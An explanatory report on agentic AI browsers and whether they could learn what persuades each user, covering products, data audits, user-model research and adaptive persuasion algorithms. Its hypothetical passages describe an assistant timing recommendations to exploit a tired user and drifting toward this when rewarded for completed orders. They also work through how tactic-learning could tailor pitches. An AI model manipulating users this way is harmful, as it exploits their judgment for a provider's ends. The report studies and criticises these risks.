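# Agentic browsers as observers of what persuades each user

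## What is an agentic browser, and why might it persuade differently?

An agentic browser is a web browser, browser extension or desktop app whose AI assistant can read web pages and act on them for the user. It fetches and displays pages like an ordinary browser, but also passes them to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model can explain a page, compare it with others, or click and type on it. By December 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the search company Perplexity all offered an agentic browser.

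These products matter to the study of persuasion because the same assistant can observe how a person responds to information and also prepares what that person reads next. Whether the design would allow a provider (the company that runs the assistant and receives its data) to influence users this way is a separate question from whether any provider does.

### The parts

Every product in this group has some form of page access. When a user opens Gemini in Chrome, the assistant in Google's browser, it receives the content of the current tab by default, and the user can add up to ten more tabs, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*. The user chats with the assistant in a side panel next to the page, where she can ask for a summary, a simpler explanation or a recommendation.

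Many of the products also have a memory. OpenAI's Atlas browser, since discontinued, could keep "browser memories", which were notes the assistant derived from the pages a person visited. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) suggested asking the assistant to find all the job postings the user had looked at the previous week and summarize the industry trends in them. Users had to turn the memories on, and could view and archive them. They could also hide any site from the assistant with a switch in the address bar.

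The last part is a set of tools that let the assistant scroll, click links, fill in forms and move between sites, often with the user's existing logins. Reading and acting on strangers' pages also exposes the assistant to prompt injection, in which it wrongly treats text in a page as an instruction.

### Buying a mattress

Suppose a woman with a sore back and $900 to spend is shopping for a mattress with every feature of her agentic browser turned on. Current or recent products offer all the functions in this example.

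She opens a long review of twelve mattresses and clicks the assistant's icon, which lets the assistant observe the page. When she asks which models suit lower back pain, it also observes that her back hurts, information the review site never receives. Its answer names three of the twelve. This is a strong form of mediation (selecting, ordering, summarizing or rewording content before the user reads it) because the assistant left out nine mattresses before she had read anything about them.

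She opens the three makers' pages in separate tabs and asks for a comparison. The assistant observes all three pages and produces a table of price, firmness and warranty. It mediates by choosing the rows, and adding a row for return fees might make a different mattress look better. Then she asks whether foam gets hot at night. The assistant cites a laboratory measurement, but she is unmoved and asks what owners think. It passes on two owners' comments, and she goes straight to the shop page. Within a couple of minutes, the assistant has observed her response to two kinds of argument. One episode is weak evidence, because she might have opened the shop page anyway. A few hundred would provide the data for a persuasion profile, a record of how one person responds to different influence tactics rather than what that person likes.

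She goes to bed without buying. Two days later, a card on her new-tab page offers to pick up where she left off. Microsoft's *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026) describes such a feature, Journeys, which sorts browsing history into topics with summaries and suggested next steps. The card mediates by putting the purchase back in front of her at a time she didn't choose. Whether she clicks on it or ignores it is one more observation about what persuades her.

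Finally she tells the assistant to order the medium-firm model wherever it is cheapest. Google's version of this, auto browse, shows the user a plan and then works through it. Gemini chooses which sites to use and may share the user's personal information with them, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. It may hand control back to the user for steps such as the final payment. The assistant mediates more here than in any summary, because she may never see the shops it passed over. It observes whether she approves, corrects or cancels the plan. If she asks the same panel three weeks later how to return a mattress, it also observes how the choice turned out.

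The companies document these systems and say they are meant to help the user. Google offers recommendations based on the user's preferences, and Microsoft offers answers that build on what the user has already seen. Neither description mentions a record of which arguments persuaded the user. Such a system could build the persuasion profile in the mattress story, but the story is not evidence that such a profile exists.

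### The products in December 2026

OpenAI has changed course most sharply. It launched Atlas for Mac computers on October 21, 2025, as a complete browser with ChatGPT at its center. On July 9, 2026, it announced that it would discontinue Atlas, and it closed the browser on August 9. Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) lists what replaced it: a fuller browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, with multiple tabs, a password manager and autofill; a cloud browser; and a side chat for Chrome. The cloud browser runs on OpenAI's servers, where agents can finish tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) interprets the closure as a bet that people will spend their time in the assistant rather than in a particular browser.

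According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, Atlas users kept access to their ChatGPT conversations, but they had to export their bookmarks themselves and their browsing history did not transfer automatically. The move from Atlas to the desktop app may have narrowed what OpenAI's assistant can observe, because someone who used Atlas for everything could show it a whole day's reading, while someone who opens the desktop app only for errands shows it much less. The Chrome extension has the opposite effect because it brings ChatGPT to people who never wanted a new browser.

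Google builds Gemini into Chrome. Supported locations include the United Kingdom, India and Japan but no member state of the European Union. Android users across the United States got the assistant in August 2026, as Sood reported in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (2026). Google first limited Chrome's auto browse feature to its two more expensive AI subscriptions. In early December it opened the feature to the cheaper AI Plus tier, but only in the United States and India, according to McNeal (2026) in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*.

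Microsoft retired its separate "Copilot Mode" in May 2026 and put the features directly into Edge, on computers and phones. Anyone in a supported market can ask Copilot, the company's assistant, about all their open tabs. With permission, it can also draw on browsing history and past chats. Only Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States can have it take actions in the browser for them, according to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*. In November the company added more features for business customers, including Remix, which lets people change a page's look in plain language and remove parts they do not want, according to a report in Chinese, 凤凰网's *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026). Endicott (2026) reported in September, in *Copilot on Windows 11 is getting its own built-in browser*, that Microsoft had also tested a browser inside its Copilot app for Windows. OpenAI ended up with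 a roughly similar arrangement.

Perplexity's Comet is still a separate browser. Perplexity launched it for Max subscribers and made it free to everyone three months later, according to Digital Watch's *Comet AI browser is now free as Perplexity launches Comet Plus service*. In September 2026, Perplexity began requiring paid credits for Comet to control the browser, which annoyed existing subscribers, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (Cubbins, 2026) reports. Perplexity was still updating the iPhone version in October. Since November, it has faced a class action over whether Comet's browsing-history switch works, according to *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026).

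Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome, an extension for Google's browser, on all its paid plans. Claude can now act without the user approving each step. A second AI system, a classifier, checks each action against the original request before it runs, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Anthropic is also rolling out a browser inside the Claude desktop app, according to its *Get started with Claude in Chrome*.

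In most of these products, having the assistant read and summarize pages costs little or nothing, while having it take actions costs money and is often available only in some countries. Far more people can therefore have an assistant summarize a page than have one shop for them. If these systems do influence people at scale in the near future, they will more likely do so through summaries and comparisons.

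### Older intermediaries

People have long relied on go-betweens that watch them and shape what they see.

| Intermediary | What it sees | What it can change | What feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad tracker | Visits to the many sites that carry its code | The ad in a slot on someone else's page | Clicks, and purchases where the advertiser reports them |
| Search engine | Queries, and clicks on results | The order of results and the text shown with them | Which result the person opens, and whether she soon searches again |
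| Social feed | Pauses, likes, shares and replies inside one app | Which posts appear, and in what order | Constant, but mostly about attention |
| Human salesperson | One customer's face, voice and questions, usually for one visit | The salesperson's own words, the offer, what to bring out first | Immediate, up to and including the sale, but from few customers |
| Agentic browser | Pages on any site the user lets it read, her questions in her own words, her approvals | Summaries, comparisons, suggestions, and the choice of site when it acts | Follow-up questions, clicks, corrections, sometimes purchases and returns |

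Most of what the last row lists is old. Trackers followed people across sites long before browsers had language models, search engines and feeds rank content and learn from the response, and salespeople have always changed their pitch when a customer frowned. The difference now is that one system can do all of this with the same person. A tracker can record that a woman looked at mattresses on four sites, but it cannot talk to her. A good salesperson can notice that laboratory figures don't persuade her and switch to stories about other customers, but he does not see her read a competitor's website, and he may not remember her next month. An assistant with memory could both follow her across sites and adapt its pitch to her responses. It can also restate what other people wrote, which a feed that only sorts posts does not do, and a user who reads the summary and skips the page sees only the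 assistant's version.

A customer in a shop knows who pays the salesperson and discounts the advice accordingly. A browser assistant presents itself as working for the user, so she has less reason to discount what it writes, and she can't see from the side panel whether its provider also works for advertisers.

There are good reasons not to overstate this, and an assistant that persuades differently does not necessarily persuade more. Google and Microsoft each already ran a browser, a search engine and an advertising business, so for them the new element is mainly the conversation. Some users will withhold pages. The feedback is also sparser than it looks in the table. People buy a mattress perhaps once in ten years, so to learn how to sell to this woman, a provider would need to use hundreds of her smaller decisions or data from people who resemble her. An assistant in the same position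 can also protect her by pointing out a return fee in a shop's small print, and a tool like Remix can remove clutter that a page's owner added to hurry her.

### Persuasion, manipulation and steering

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave an influential account of persuasion, coercion and manipulation in *Online Manipulation* (2019). To them, persuasion offers a person reasons she can evaluate, while coercion takes away her acceptable alternatives. In both cases she knows what is happening. Manipulation influences her decision in a way she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of, typically by exploiting some weakness in how she decides. They add that digital tools are well suited to manipulation because people stop noticing a tool once they are used to it.

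Requiring manipulation to be hidden may be too strict. Someone being guilt-tripped often sees exactly what the other person is doing and gives in anyway, and most people would still call that manipulation. A slightly wider definition that covers both hidden and open cases is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, often by staying hidden.

Steering means moving a user's choice or belief toward an outcome that someone else has set. An assistant can steer by giving good reasons, as an honest salesperson does. It can also manipulate without steering, for instance if a user asks for help spending less and the assistant invents a stock shortage to put her off a purchase.

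In a hard case, the woman reads in her side panel at 11:40 at night, after a long day, that one mattress fits her budget, has a 100-night trial and is in stock, with an offer to order it. Every word is true, the mattress suits her, and she accepts the offer.

If she asked the question at 11:39, this is plain persuasion. She was tired, but nobody chose the hour for that reason. Suppose instead that the recommendation was ready at noon, and the system held it back because she approves more purchases late at night. She can still weigh the reasons, but the system is taking advantage of her tiredness, and she has no practical way to discover the delay. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, this is manipulation even though the reasons are true. If the delay serves the provider's or the shop's sales target, it is also steering. If she had told the assistant to save such questions for the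 evening because she has time then, the delay would be neither manipulation nor steering.

In a more awkward variant, a provider trains its system to maximize completed orders and the system drifts toward late-night suggestions, but no employee decides to exploit fatigue or even notices the shift. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires an intention has to find one somewhere, perhaps in the decision to reward completed orders without checking how the system got them. A definition based only on how the influence works avoids this problem, because the delay exploits her tiredness whether or not anyone planned it.

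One practical test is to imagine telling her why the browser waited. "I waited until now because you say yes more often at night" would probably end the sale, while "you asked me to wait until the evening" would not. An outside investigator would find it harder to tell the two cases apart, because innocent and manipulative delays can leave identical conversations on the screen. The investigator would need a record of when the recommendation was ready and why the system held it back, and the provider is the one in a position to keep it.

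## What does the assistant see, and what can be inferred from it?

What an agentic browser can learn about a person depends on what data its provider receives and what the provider keeps. OpenAI published rules on both for Atlas. Atlas is no longer available, but its rules cover every step from a web page to a stored note about the reader.

### From page to memory in Atlas

When a user had turned on browser memories, Atlas sent the content of visited pages to OpenAI's servers, which summarized it, according to *ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI's guide to the browser's data controls. Filters were meant to keep government ID numbers, bank details, passwords, addresses, and medical and financial records out of the summaries. OpenAI blocked summaries of certain sensitive sites, such as adult sites. It deleted the page content right after summarizing it and deleted the filtered summaries within seven days.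 Before deleting the summaries, it used them to update the user's browser memories, for which it set no time limit. Users with macOS 26 could have their own computer write the summaries, so that the page content never went to OpenAI.

In one of OpenAI's sample memories, the user "regularly browses Song Tea & ceramics and Steepster for specialty tea shopping". The software has to compare several visits to tell that they are regular, and it has to guess their purpose. Another sample describes a user as planning a trip to Big Sur, based on visits to a chamber of commerce site, travel sites and several resorts' websites. That is a reasonable guess, but someone setting a short story in Big Sur might open the same pages.

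The seven-day rule therefore deleted the record of what users had read but kept the conclusions drawn from it. This protected users from a leak of everything they had read, but did much less to limit what OpenAI could know about them, because a note that someone is planning a trip is more useful than forty saved pages about hotels.

If a user deleted her browsing history, that also deleted the memories drawn from it, but deleting her chats did not. OpenAI didn't train its models on browsed pages by default. But if she allowed training on her chats, that permission also covered pages she attached through the side panel and any browser memories that informed the chats. The browser has since closed, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, former users shouldn't assume that uninstalling Atlas deletes its data, but they can send requests through the company's privacy portal.

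### OpenAI's rules after Atlas

OpenAI's newer tools read pages task by task. One is a Chrome extension that lets Codex, the company's agent for coding and other computer work, operate inside accounts where the user has signed in. By default, Codex asks before using each new website. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the company keeps no separate, complete record of what the agent does in Chrome, but it stores whatever enters the task, including page text, screenshots and summaries. Codex can also request the user's browsing history, which may include activity on her other devices. It has to ask every time, because OpenAI offers no "always allow" setting for history.

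Chrome's own permission prompt is far broader and may cover reading and changing all the user's data on all websites. The tighter limits come from OpenAI's software and settings, so OpenAI could loosen them without any change to what the browser allows.

ChatGPT's general memory is a separate system. Depending on the user's plan and region, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. That list doesn't include browsing, but ChatGPT could presumably still remember something from a page that ends up in a chat. If a user stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. The chats themselves remain, and ChatGPT may derive new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

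The conclusions stored in OpenAI's newer memory are also harder for users to inspect. Atlas had a list of browser memories that users could always open. ChatGPT now offers a high-level summary that may omit details, and the sources it displays under an answer may not include everything that shaped the answer. Microsoft's Journeys, unlike OpenAI's newer tools, still works from a person's general browsing.

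### What leaves the browser

A company's rules describe what it intends to do with data, but finding out what an assistant actually sends requires looking at its traffic. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) examined the traffic of popular AI assistants installed as Chrome extensions. They placed a proxy, a program that relays traffic and can decrypt it, between a laptop and the internet. Then they visited twenty websites with each assistant. Ten were public and ten required a login, including a university health portal, an email account and the US tax agency's site. On each site, they asked the assistant for a summary and then asked it a follow-up question.

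The final version, which Vekaria and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2025, covers nine assistants. They are Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, Harpa, TinaMind and an extension called Copilot: AI Assistant. An earlier version also covers a tenth, Wiseone, and gives results for each product.

In the earlier version, five of the nine assistants (Harpa, Merlin, MaxAI, ChatGPT for Google and Monica) extracted content on all twenty sites. Harpa took the full page every time, including health records, student records and private messages, although it was listed in Chrome's extension store as not collecting user data. On banking, dating and streaming sites, most assistants missed parts of the page or got details wrong. Only Merlin captured what the user typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a tax refund page.

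Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and the company's servers then fetched the page. Those servers were not signed in as the user, so on a private site they got only the version any stranger would get. An agentic browser that works inside someone's email can't use this safeguard, because it has to read the private page.

Vekaria and colleagues found no sign that any assistant recorded ordinary scrolling and clicking in the background, but Sider and Copilot: AI Assistant started on their own whenever the user ran a web search. Harpa and Copilot: AI Assistant kept the user's whole chat history in the browser and sent it with every new question.

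Some assistants sent data to other companies. Merlin sent users' questions, word for word, to Google Analytics, a service that measures how people use websites and apps. Sider and TinaMind sent chat and user identifiers to Google's analytics services. UC Davis' article about the study, *Big Help or Big Brother?*, says Harpa and MaxAI sent the addresses of visited pages to Mixpanel, an analytics company that can also replay what a user did on screen.

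To test whether assistants draw conclusions about a user from the pages they collect, the team invented a rich millennial man from southern California who liked horses. In some sessions they stated these facts outright, in a Google search or in the assistant's panel. In others they browsed ten pages that hinted at the facts, such as listings of expensive vintage cars, either with or without having the assistant summarize each page. Then they asked the assistant yes-or-no questions about the man's location, age, gender, wealth and interests. They ran each test three times and used the majority answer. The table shows how many of the five attributes each assistant confirmed.

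| Assistant | No information | Facts stated outright | Browsing only | Browsing with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sider | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Monica | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| ChatGPT for Google | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Merlin | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MaxAI | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harpa | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| TinaMind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot: AI Assistant | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Nearly all the assistants' successes came when the researchers had just told them the answer. Browsing alone added one attribute for Merlin and two for MaxAI. Sider and Monica confirmed two attributes after browsing, but they had confirmed the same two with no information.

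In a new tab, four assistants (Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google and Copilot: AI Assistant) suggested vacation activities with horses, apparently using what they had been told earlier. The evidence for this is clear only for ChatGPT for Google and Copilot. Sider and Monica suggested such activities even in the sessions without any information, perhaps because the test questions revealed the interest. Their companies may also have kept data from earlier sessions, which the researchers acknowledge they couldn't rule out.

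The audit is strong evidence that these extensions collected private pages, but only weak evidence that they built profiles from reading alone. It also tested older products, several of which ran on small models. An assistant with a current model and browser memory would probably infer more. None of the nine was Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge, Claude in Chrome or Atlas, and the Perplexity product was an extension rather than the Comet browser.

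### Leaks from chat services

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of nine AI chat services and the Android apps of the eight that had one. It did not cover browsers. Every service included at least one outside advertising or tracking company, and the study counted 44 outside organizations in total.

Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed material from conversations to outside companies, including conversation addresses, titles, prompts and screenshots, often with an identifier that persisted between visits. Some services put conversations at public addresses with no access control, so a tracker that received the address could open the whole conversation, though this doesn't prove that any did. Some trackers became active only after the user accepted optional cookies.

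*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) followed a single prompt, "pregnancy test near me", through 20 chatbot websites. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company. Three sent Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay a visitor's session, readable text from both the prompt and the answer. More often the leak was indirect. Many chat sites give each conversation its own address, some turn the prompt into a page title, and standard analytics code collects both from any page it runs on. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) also traced many leaks to this kind of routine collection and described them as unintentional. It found that a substantial number of platforms leaked users' registered email addresses, which let the recipient connect a conversation to a person.

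Gemini was one of the three chatbots that contacted no outside company. It did send page titles to Google Analytics, but Google owns that service too. A count of outside recipients therefore misses data that moves within a company that has both an assistant and an advertising business.

These leaks may not occur in an agentic browser. They depend on a chat having its own web page with tracking code, and a conversation in a browser's side panel may have no such page. Researchers would have to inspect the panel's traffic separately, as the UC Davis team did for extensions.

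### From traces to a user model

A user model is a set of inferences about a person's traits, beliefs, plans and preferences. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) present the General User Model (GUM), research software that builds a user model from almost anything a person does on a computer. They recommend running it only on hardware that the user controls. GUM is not a browser, but an agentic browser with broad permissions could gather much of the same input.

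When the person types or clicks, the system takes screenshots, and an AI model turns them into text. An audit step then tries to discard material that this person wouldn't expect the system to keep, such as a bank password.

What remains goes through three steps. In the propose step, a language model writes a statement about the person, explains its reasoning and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. It also rates how quickly the statement will go out of date, since "is debugging a memory leak" expires sooner than "is a Ph.D. student". In the retrieve step, the system searches its older statements, favoring those that are relevant, recent and different from each other. In the revise step, the model compares old and new statements and rewrites them, raising or lowering its confidence.

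The paper illustrates this with its first author, who likes ice cream. The system noted, with a confidence of 6, that he looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and then, with the same confidence, that he had messaged recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It revised these two moderately certain observations into a general statement that ice cream recipes regularly distracted him, which it treated as certain, with a confidence of 10.

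In an accuracy test, 18 participants each fed the system their last 200 emails and judged a sample of the resulting statements. On average, they rated 76% of the statements as correct, and they gave that rating to every statement with the top confidence score. Two simpler versions of the system, one without the retrieve step and one without both the retrieve and revise steps, did about as well, at 73% and 74%. In side-by-side comparisons, however, participants preferred the full version's statements.

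The full version also had better confidence scores. Shaikh and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct statement counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The full version scored 0.17, against 0.36 for the version without retrieval. But that is only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 that a system would get by giving every statement a confidence of 76%. Almost all the remaining error came from underconfidence, meaning that the statements were right more often than their scores implied.

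Even the correct statements may not have been specific to the participant. For example, one was that the participant values privacy, which most people would accept about themselves. The study didn't test how many statements written about other people the participants would also have accepted as true of themselves.

In a second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They rated 79% of the sampled statements as correct, though the confidence scores were worse, with a Brier score of 0.28. All five were acquaintances of the researchers or acquaintances of acquaintances, so the result is weak evidence about the general public. Gumbo, an assistant built on the model, planned one participant's move, taking into account the budget, the roommate, the moving date and the participant's worry about the move. About half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English.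 The system also inferred which video game characters another participant liked from where they paused a stream and which parts they replayed. Here it was learning from a person's reaction to content as well as from the content itself.

Gumbo also used the model to decide when to interrupt. It estimated the probability $P$ that the person would value a suggestion, the benefit $B$ of a good suggestion, the cost $C_{FP}$ of a useless interruption and the cost $C_{FN}$ of withholding something useful. Its rule amounts to interrupting when

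$$P > \frac{C_{FP}}{B + C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If the benefit is 4 and each cost is 2, Gumbo interrupts when the chance of a useful suggestion is above 25%. In the study, all these estimates concerned the user's interests, but a provider could add its own revenue to the benefit. Raising the benefit from 4 to 12 would lower the threshold to 12.5%, and the user would see more suggestions even though the system had no new information about her. Shaikh and colleagues list persuasion and advertising among the risks of such models.

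Some users may hold back at first when a system like this watches them. One participant worried about what to say for about a day and then stopped caring. Some participants forgot the system was running. Two of the five participants asked to keep using it after the study.

### Identity and personality

A provider usually knows who a user is, because people sign in. Outside trackers can often learn this too. Jazlan and colleagues found that some chatbots passed names and email addresses to support and analytics services, and some passed on hashed email addresses. A hash is a code computed from the address, and the same address always produces the same code, so a company that already has the address can compute the hash and match it.

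A handful of ordinary details can identify a person even after names are removed. Suppose a browsing session reveals five unrelated facts about someone, such as an employer, a medical condition and an unusual hobby, and one person in twenty shares each fact. On average, fewer than one person in a city of a million would match all five. Real facts tend to be correlated, so in practice identifying someone would take more than this calculation suggests. The arithmetic shows that identification is possible, but it doesn't show how often it would succeed on real browsing sessions.

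There is also evidence that language models can infer personal traits. Vekaria and colleagues cite work by Staab and colleagues in which a model's first guess about private attributes was right 85% of the time. But that model worked from people's posts on sites such as Reddit. People choose their words when they write a post, so it reveals more about them than a page they happened to open.

The evidence on personality is weaker still. Participants in the GUM studies readily agreed with statements about their jobs and research, but were divided over statements about their character. The system concluded that one participant who ordered food deliveries valued convenience and would pay for it. It described another as unhappy at work, which the participant marked as correct. Some people found such statements entertaining, one found them judgmental, and one felt validated. One participant suggested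 that people use the system instead of asking about zodiac signs. Many people also find their horoscopes accurate, so participants' agreement is weak evidence that the statements were correct. The researchers didn't compare the statements with a personality questionnaire or with the views of people who knew the participants well.

An accurate user model is different from a persuasion profile. A provider can know that someone is unhappy at work without knowing whether a salary figure or a friend's story would get her to apply for another job.

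### Missing information

Browsing data often can't show why a person did something. In the GUM email study, one participant had received a phishing email, and the system inferred with fairly high confidence that the participant was interested in its subject. Similarly, the mattress shopper may have visited the shop page because the owners' comments persuaded her, because she wanted to check the price, or because she was tired of comparing. A log of her clicks would be the same in all three cases.

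The assistant also misses what happens outside the browser. A participant in the screen study regretted that the system couldn't see what happened on their phone, and someone in the email study pointed out that the emails in that account weren't representative of their life. If the mattress shopper tries a bed in a store and buys it there, her browser may record an abandoned plan. A provider that used this record to judge its recommendations would count a success as a failure. The models in these studies were much weaker than today's. Better models would make fewer mistakes in reading a screen, but they still couldn't observe what happens in a store.

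Finally, a provider usually receives data from an account and has to assume that one person uses it. Suppose the shopper's teenage son borrows her laptop to read about motorcycles and her husband uses it to compare pensions. A system that revises its statements as new evidence arrives might infer that she is a cautious saver with a growing interest in motorcycles. Its confidence could even grow as the three of them kept using the laptop.

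## Can it learn what persuades a particular person?

A persuasion profile of the mattress shopper would show which tactics work on her, which a provider can't tell just from knowing that she likes firm beds and is careful with money. A seller can use her preferences to decide what to offer and her persuasion profile to decide how to present it. The profile might therefore help sell her very different products. If owners' comments sway her on mattresses, they might also sway her on insurance.

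### Tactics that backfire

Much of the research on persuasion profiles uses categories from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. Three are easy to put into a line of text: authority (experts recommend this), consensus (many other people chose this) and scarcity (this may soon be gone). Each has been persuasive on average in many earlier studies.

In *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, Kaptein and Eckles (2012) found in two experiments that an average can hide large differences between people. In one, 179 students rated science fiction novels online on ten-point scales, including how likely they would be to buy them. Each novel came with a supposed reason for its selection, such as "Over a million copies sold!" The analysis compared two such messages for each of three persuasion tactics with two neutral messages.

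On average, authority and consensus raised the ratings, while scarcity had no clear effect. Yet the estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41.3% of the students. Kaptein and Eckles think this figure is too high because each student's estimate is noisy. By a stricter count, consensus clearly lowered the ratings given by 23 students, or 12.8%. Some people who reacted badly to one tactic reacted well to another, so they weren't simply hard to persuade. Demographic data and personality scores helped predict the reactions but left much of the variation unexplained.

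A student might also react badly to a bestseller label because she is in a bad mood that day. To check this, the second experiment had 70 students use a mock online bookstore in three sessions, about a week apart. The differences between students persisted from week to week. This showed that people have stable preferences among tactics, but without neutral messages for comparison, the experiment couldn't show that a tactic keeps backfiring on the same person. Both experiments measured book ratings, and a person can rate a book highly without buying it.

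### The learning rule

According to *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012), a system that builds such a profile automatically must be able to recognize the same person each time, present the same request in different ways, and measure whether the request worked. An agentic browser can recognize the user when she signs in, vary how it presents a request whenever the assistant writes a summary or suggestion, and measure the request's effect on anything she does in the browser.

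The system then estimates how often each tactic succeeds with her. It needs a starting guess, which a Beta distribution can supply. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior works as if the system had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. If the system then tries the tactic *n* times and succeeds *s* times, its new estimate of the success rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{a + s}{a + b + n}$$

Suppose the system starts with a Beta(2, 18) prior for every tactic, which is a guess that the tactic leads to a purchase 10% of the time, weighted as 20 observations. It recommends products to the mattress shopper ten times with owners' comments, and she buys three times, so the estimate for that tactic rises to 5/30, or 17%. It also recommends products ten times with laboratory figures, and she never buys, so that estimate falls to 2/30, or 7%. The raw rates were 30% and 0%, but the prior keeps both estimates closer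 to 10% because ten tries are not much evidence.

Switching to owners' comments from then on would be a mistake, because a tactic that really works 15% of the time will still fail ten times in a row about one time in five. If the system dropped laboratory figures now, it might never find out that it had been unlucky, but if it kept testing both tactics equally, it would use half its chances on the one that is probably worse. Statisticians call this the trade-off between exploring and exploiting.

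Kaptein and van Halteren used randomized probability matching. Each time, the system draws one random value from the current distribution for each tactic and uses the tactic with the highest draw. A tactic with little data has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw and the system tries it again. In the example, the system would choose laboratory figures about one time in ten. If they kept failing, it would choose them less and less often.

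This rule assumes that a tactic's success rate stays constant, so a success from last year counts as much as one from yesterday. But people get tired of messages. The success rate also includes purchases the shopper would have made without the tactic. If the shopper would have bought 12% of the products after a plain recommendation, owners' comments with a success rate of 17% added only five percentage points. The system can measure this difference only if it sometimes makes a plain recommendation.

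### The email trial

Kaptein and van Halteren tested the method on 1,129 customers of a commercial fitness service in the first half of 2011. The customers wore an activity monitor and uploaded its data by connecting it to a computer. Anyone who hadn't uploaded for three days got a reminder by email, and another after six days. The researchers could add a short paragraph that used authority, consensus or scarcity. A hidden image recorded when the customer opened the email, and the system counted a success if she uploaded her data within the next 24 hours.

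The researchers randomly assigned customers to four groups. One group always got the standard email. A second always got an authority message, because people in a pretest had rated those messages the most motivating. A third got a random mix of all the versions, and the fourth got messages chosen by the learning rule.

| How the email was chosen | Successful reminders | Customers who dropped out |
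|---|---|---|
| Standard email | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Authority message | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random mix | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Learning rule | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The standard email had the highest success rate, but the differences between the four groups could have been due to chance. The evidence for the learning rule comes from the change over time: reminders became less effective as customers received more of them, and this decline was slowest in the learning group. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of success after ten reminders were about a third lower with the standard email or the authority message than with the learning rule. This result depends partly on the model's assumption that all four groups started at the same success rate.

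The random mix is the most important comparison, because it also varied the emails but learned nothing about the customers. The learning rule did slightly better than the random mix over time, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). The learning rule also had the lowest dropout rate, but the differences in dropout between groups could also have been due to chance. Perhaps customers got less bored when the emails changed. The trial found evidence that individuals responded differently to the tactics, but it didn't show that the system had learned enough to be useful.

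### How many tries it takes

The average customer in the learning group received about nine reminders. Spread over four kinds of message, that is just over two tries for each. A common rule of thumb shows how far this is from enough. To reliably tell apart two success rates that differ by *d* and average *p*, a system needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

tries of each tactic. "Reliably" here means an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

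If one tactic works 10% of the time and another 15%, *p* is 0.125 and *d* is 0.05, so the system needs about 700 tries of each. At one comparable shopping decision a day, collecting that many from the mattress shopper would take almost four years, and her tastes and budget would change in the meantime. If the rates are 10% and 40%, about 33 tries of each are enough. A system can therefore learn large differences in how one person responds to tactics fairly quickly, but it would rarely get enough data from that person alone to learn small ones.

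The number of tries matters less to a seller than to a scientist, because a seller can start using one tactic more often before it is sure that tactic is better. Randomized probability matching starts doing this after a few responses. When the difference between tactics is small, the seller also loses little by choosing the wrong one for one person. Over millions of users, however, an increase in the success rate from 10% to 15% would mean 50% more sales.

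### Learning from other people

A provider with many users can base its first guess about a new user on what works on average for others. It could show one tactic to 700 people and another to 700 others on the same day, and get a good estimate of which works better on average. Kaptein and van Halteren give the example of a message that works on 70% of people but has worked only 30% of the time on one visitor. The best estimate for this visitor is somewhere between the two.

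The system's estimate gets closer to 30% as it gathers more evidence about her. Suppose it gives the general average the weight of 20 observations, which corresponds to a Beta(14, 6) prior. After 3 successes in 10 tries, it would estimate the success rate for her at 57%. After 30 successes in 100 tries, it would estimate 37%, because its observations of her outweigh the general average.

Pooling can help even more if people fall into recognizable groups. For example, data from other shoppers might show two equally common types. One type buys after 40% of recommendations with owners' comments and 10% of those with laboratory figures, and the other does the reverse. If the mattress shopper buys four times out of ten with owners' comments and once out of ten with laboratory figures, the odds are more than 200 to 1 that she belongs to the first type. The system could conclude this after 20 tries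 instead of the 66 or so it would need without the other shoppers' data.

Real people don't fall into two types, so the savings would be smaller. A detailed user model, like the one the General User Model software builds, might help a provider find people who resemble her. But in the book experiments, students with similar demographics and personality scores still reacted differently, so similar responses to earlier messages would probably be a better guide than similar ages or jobs.

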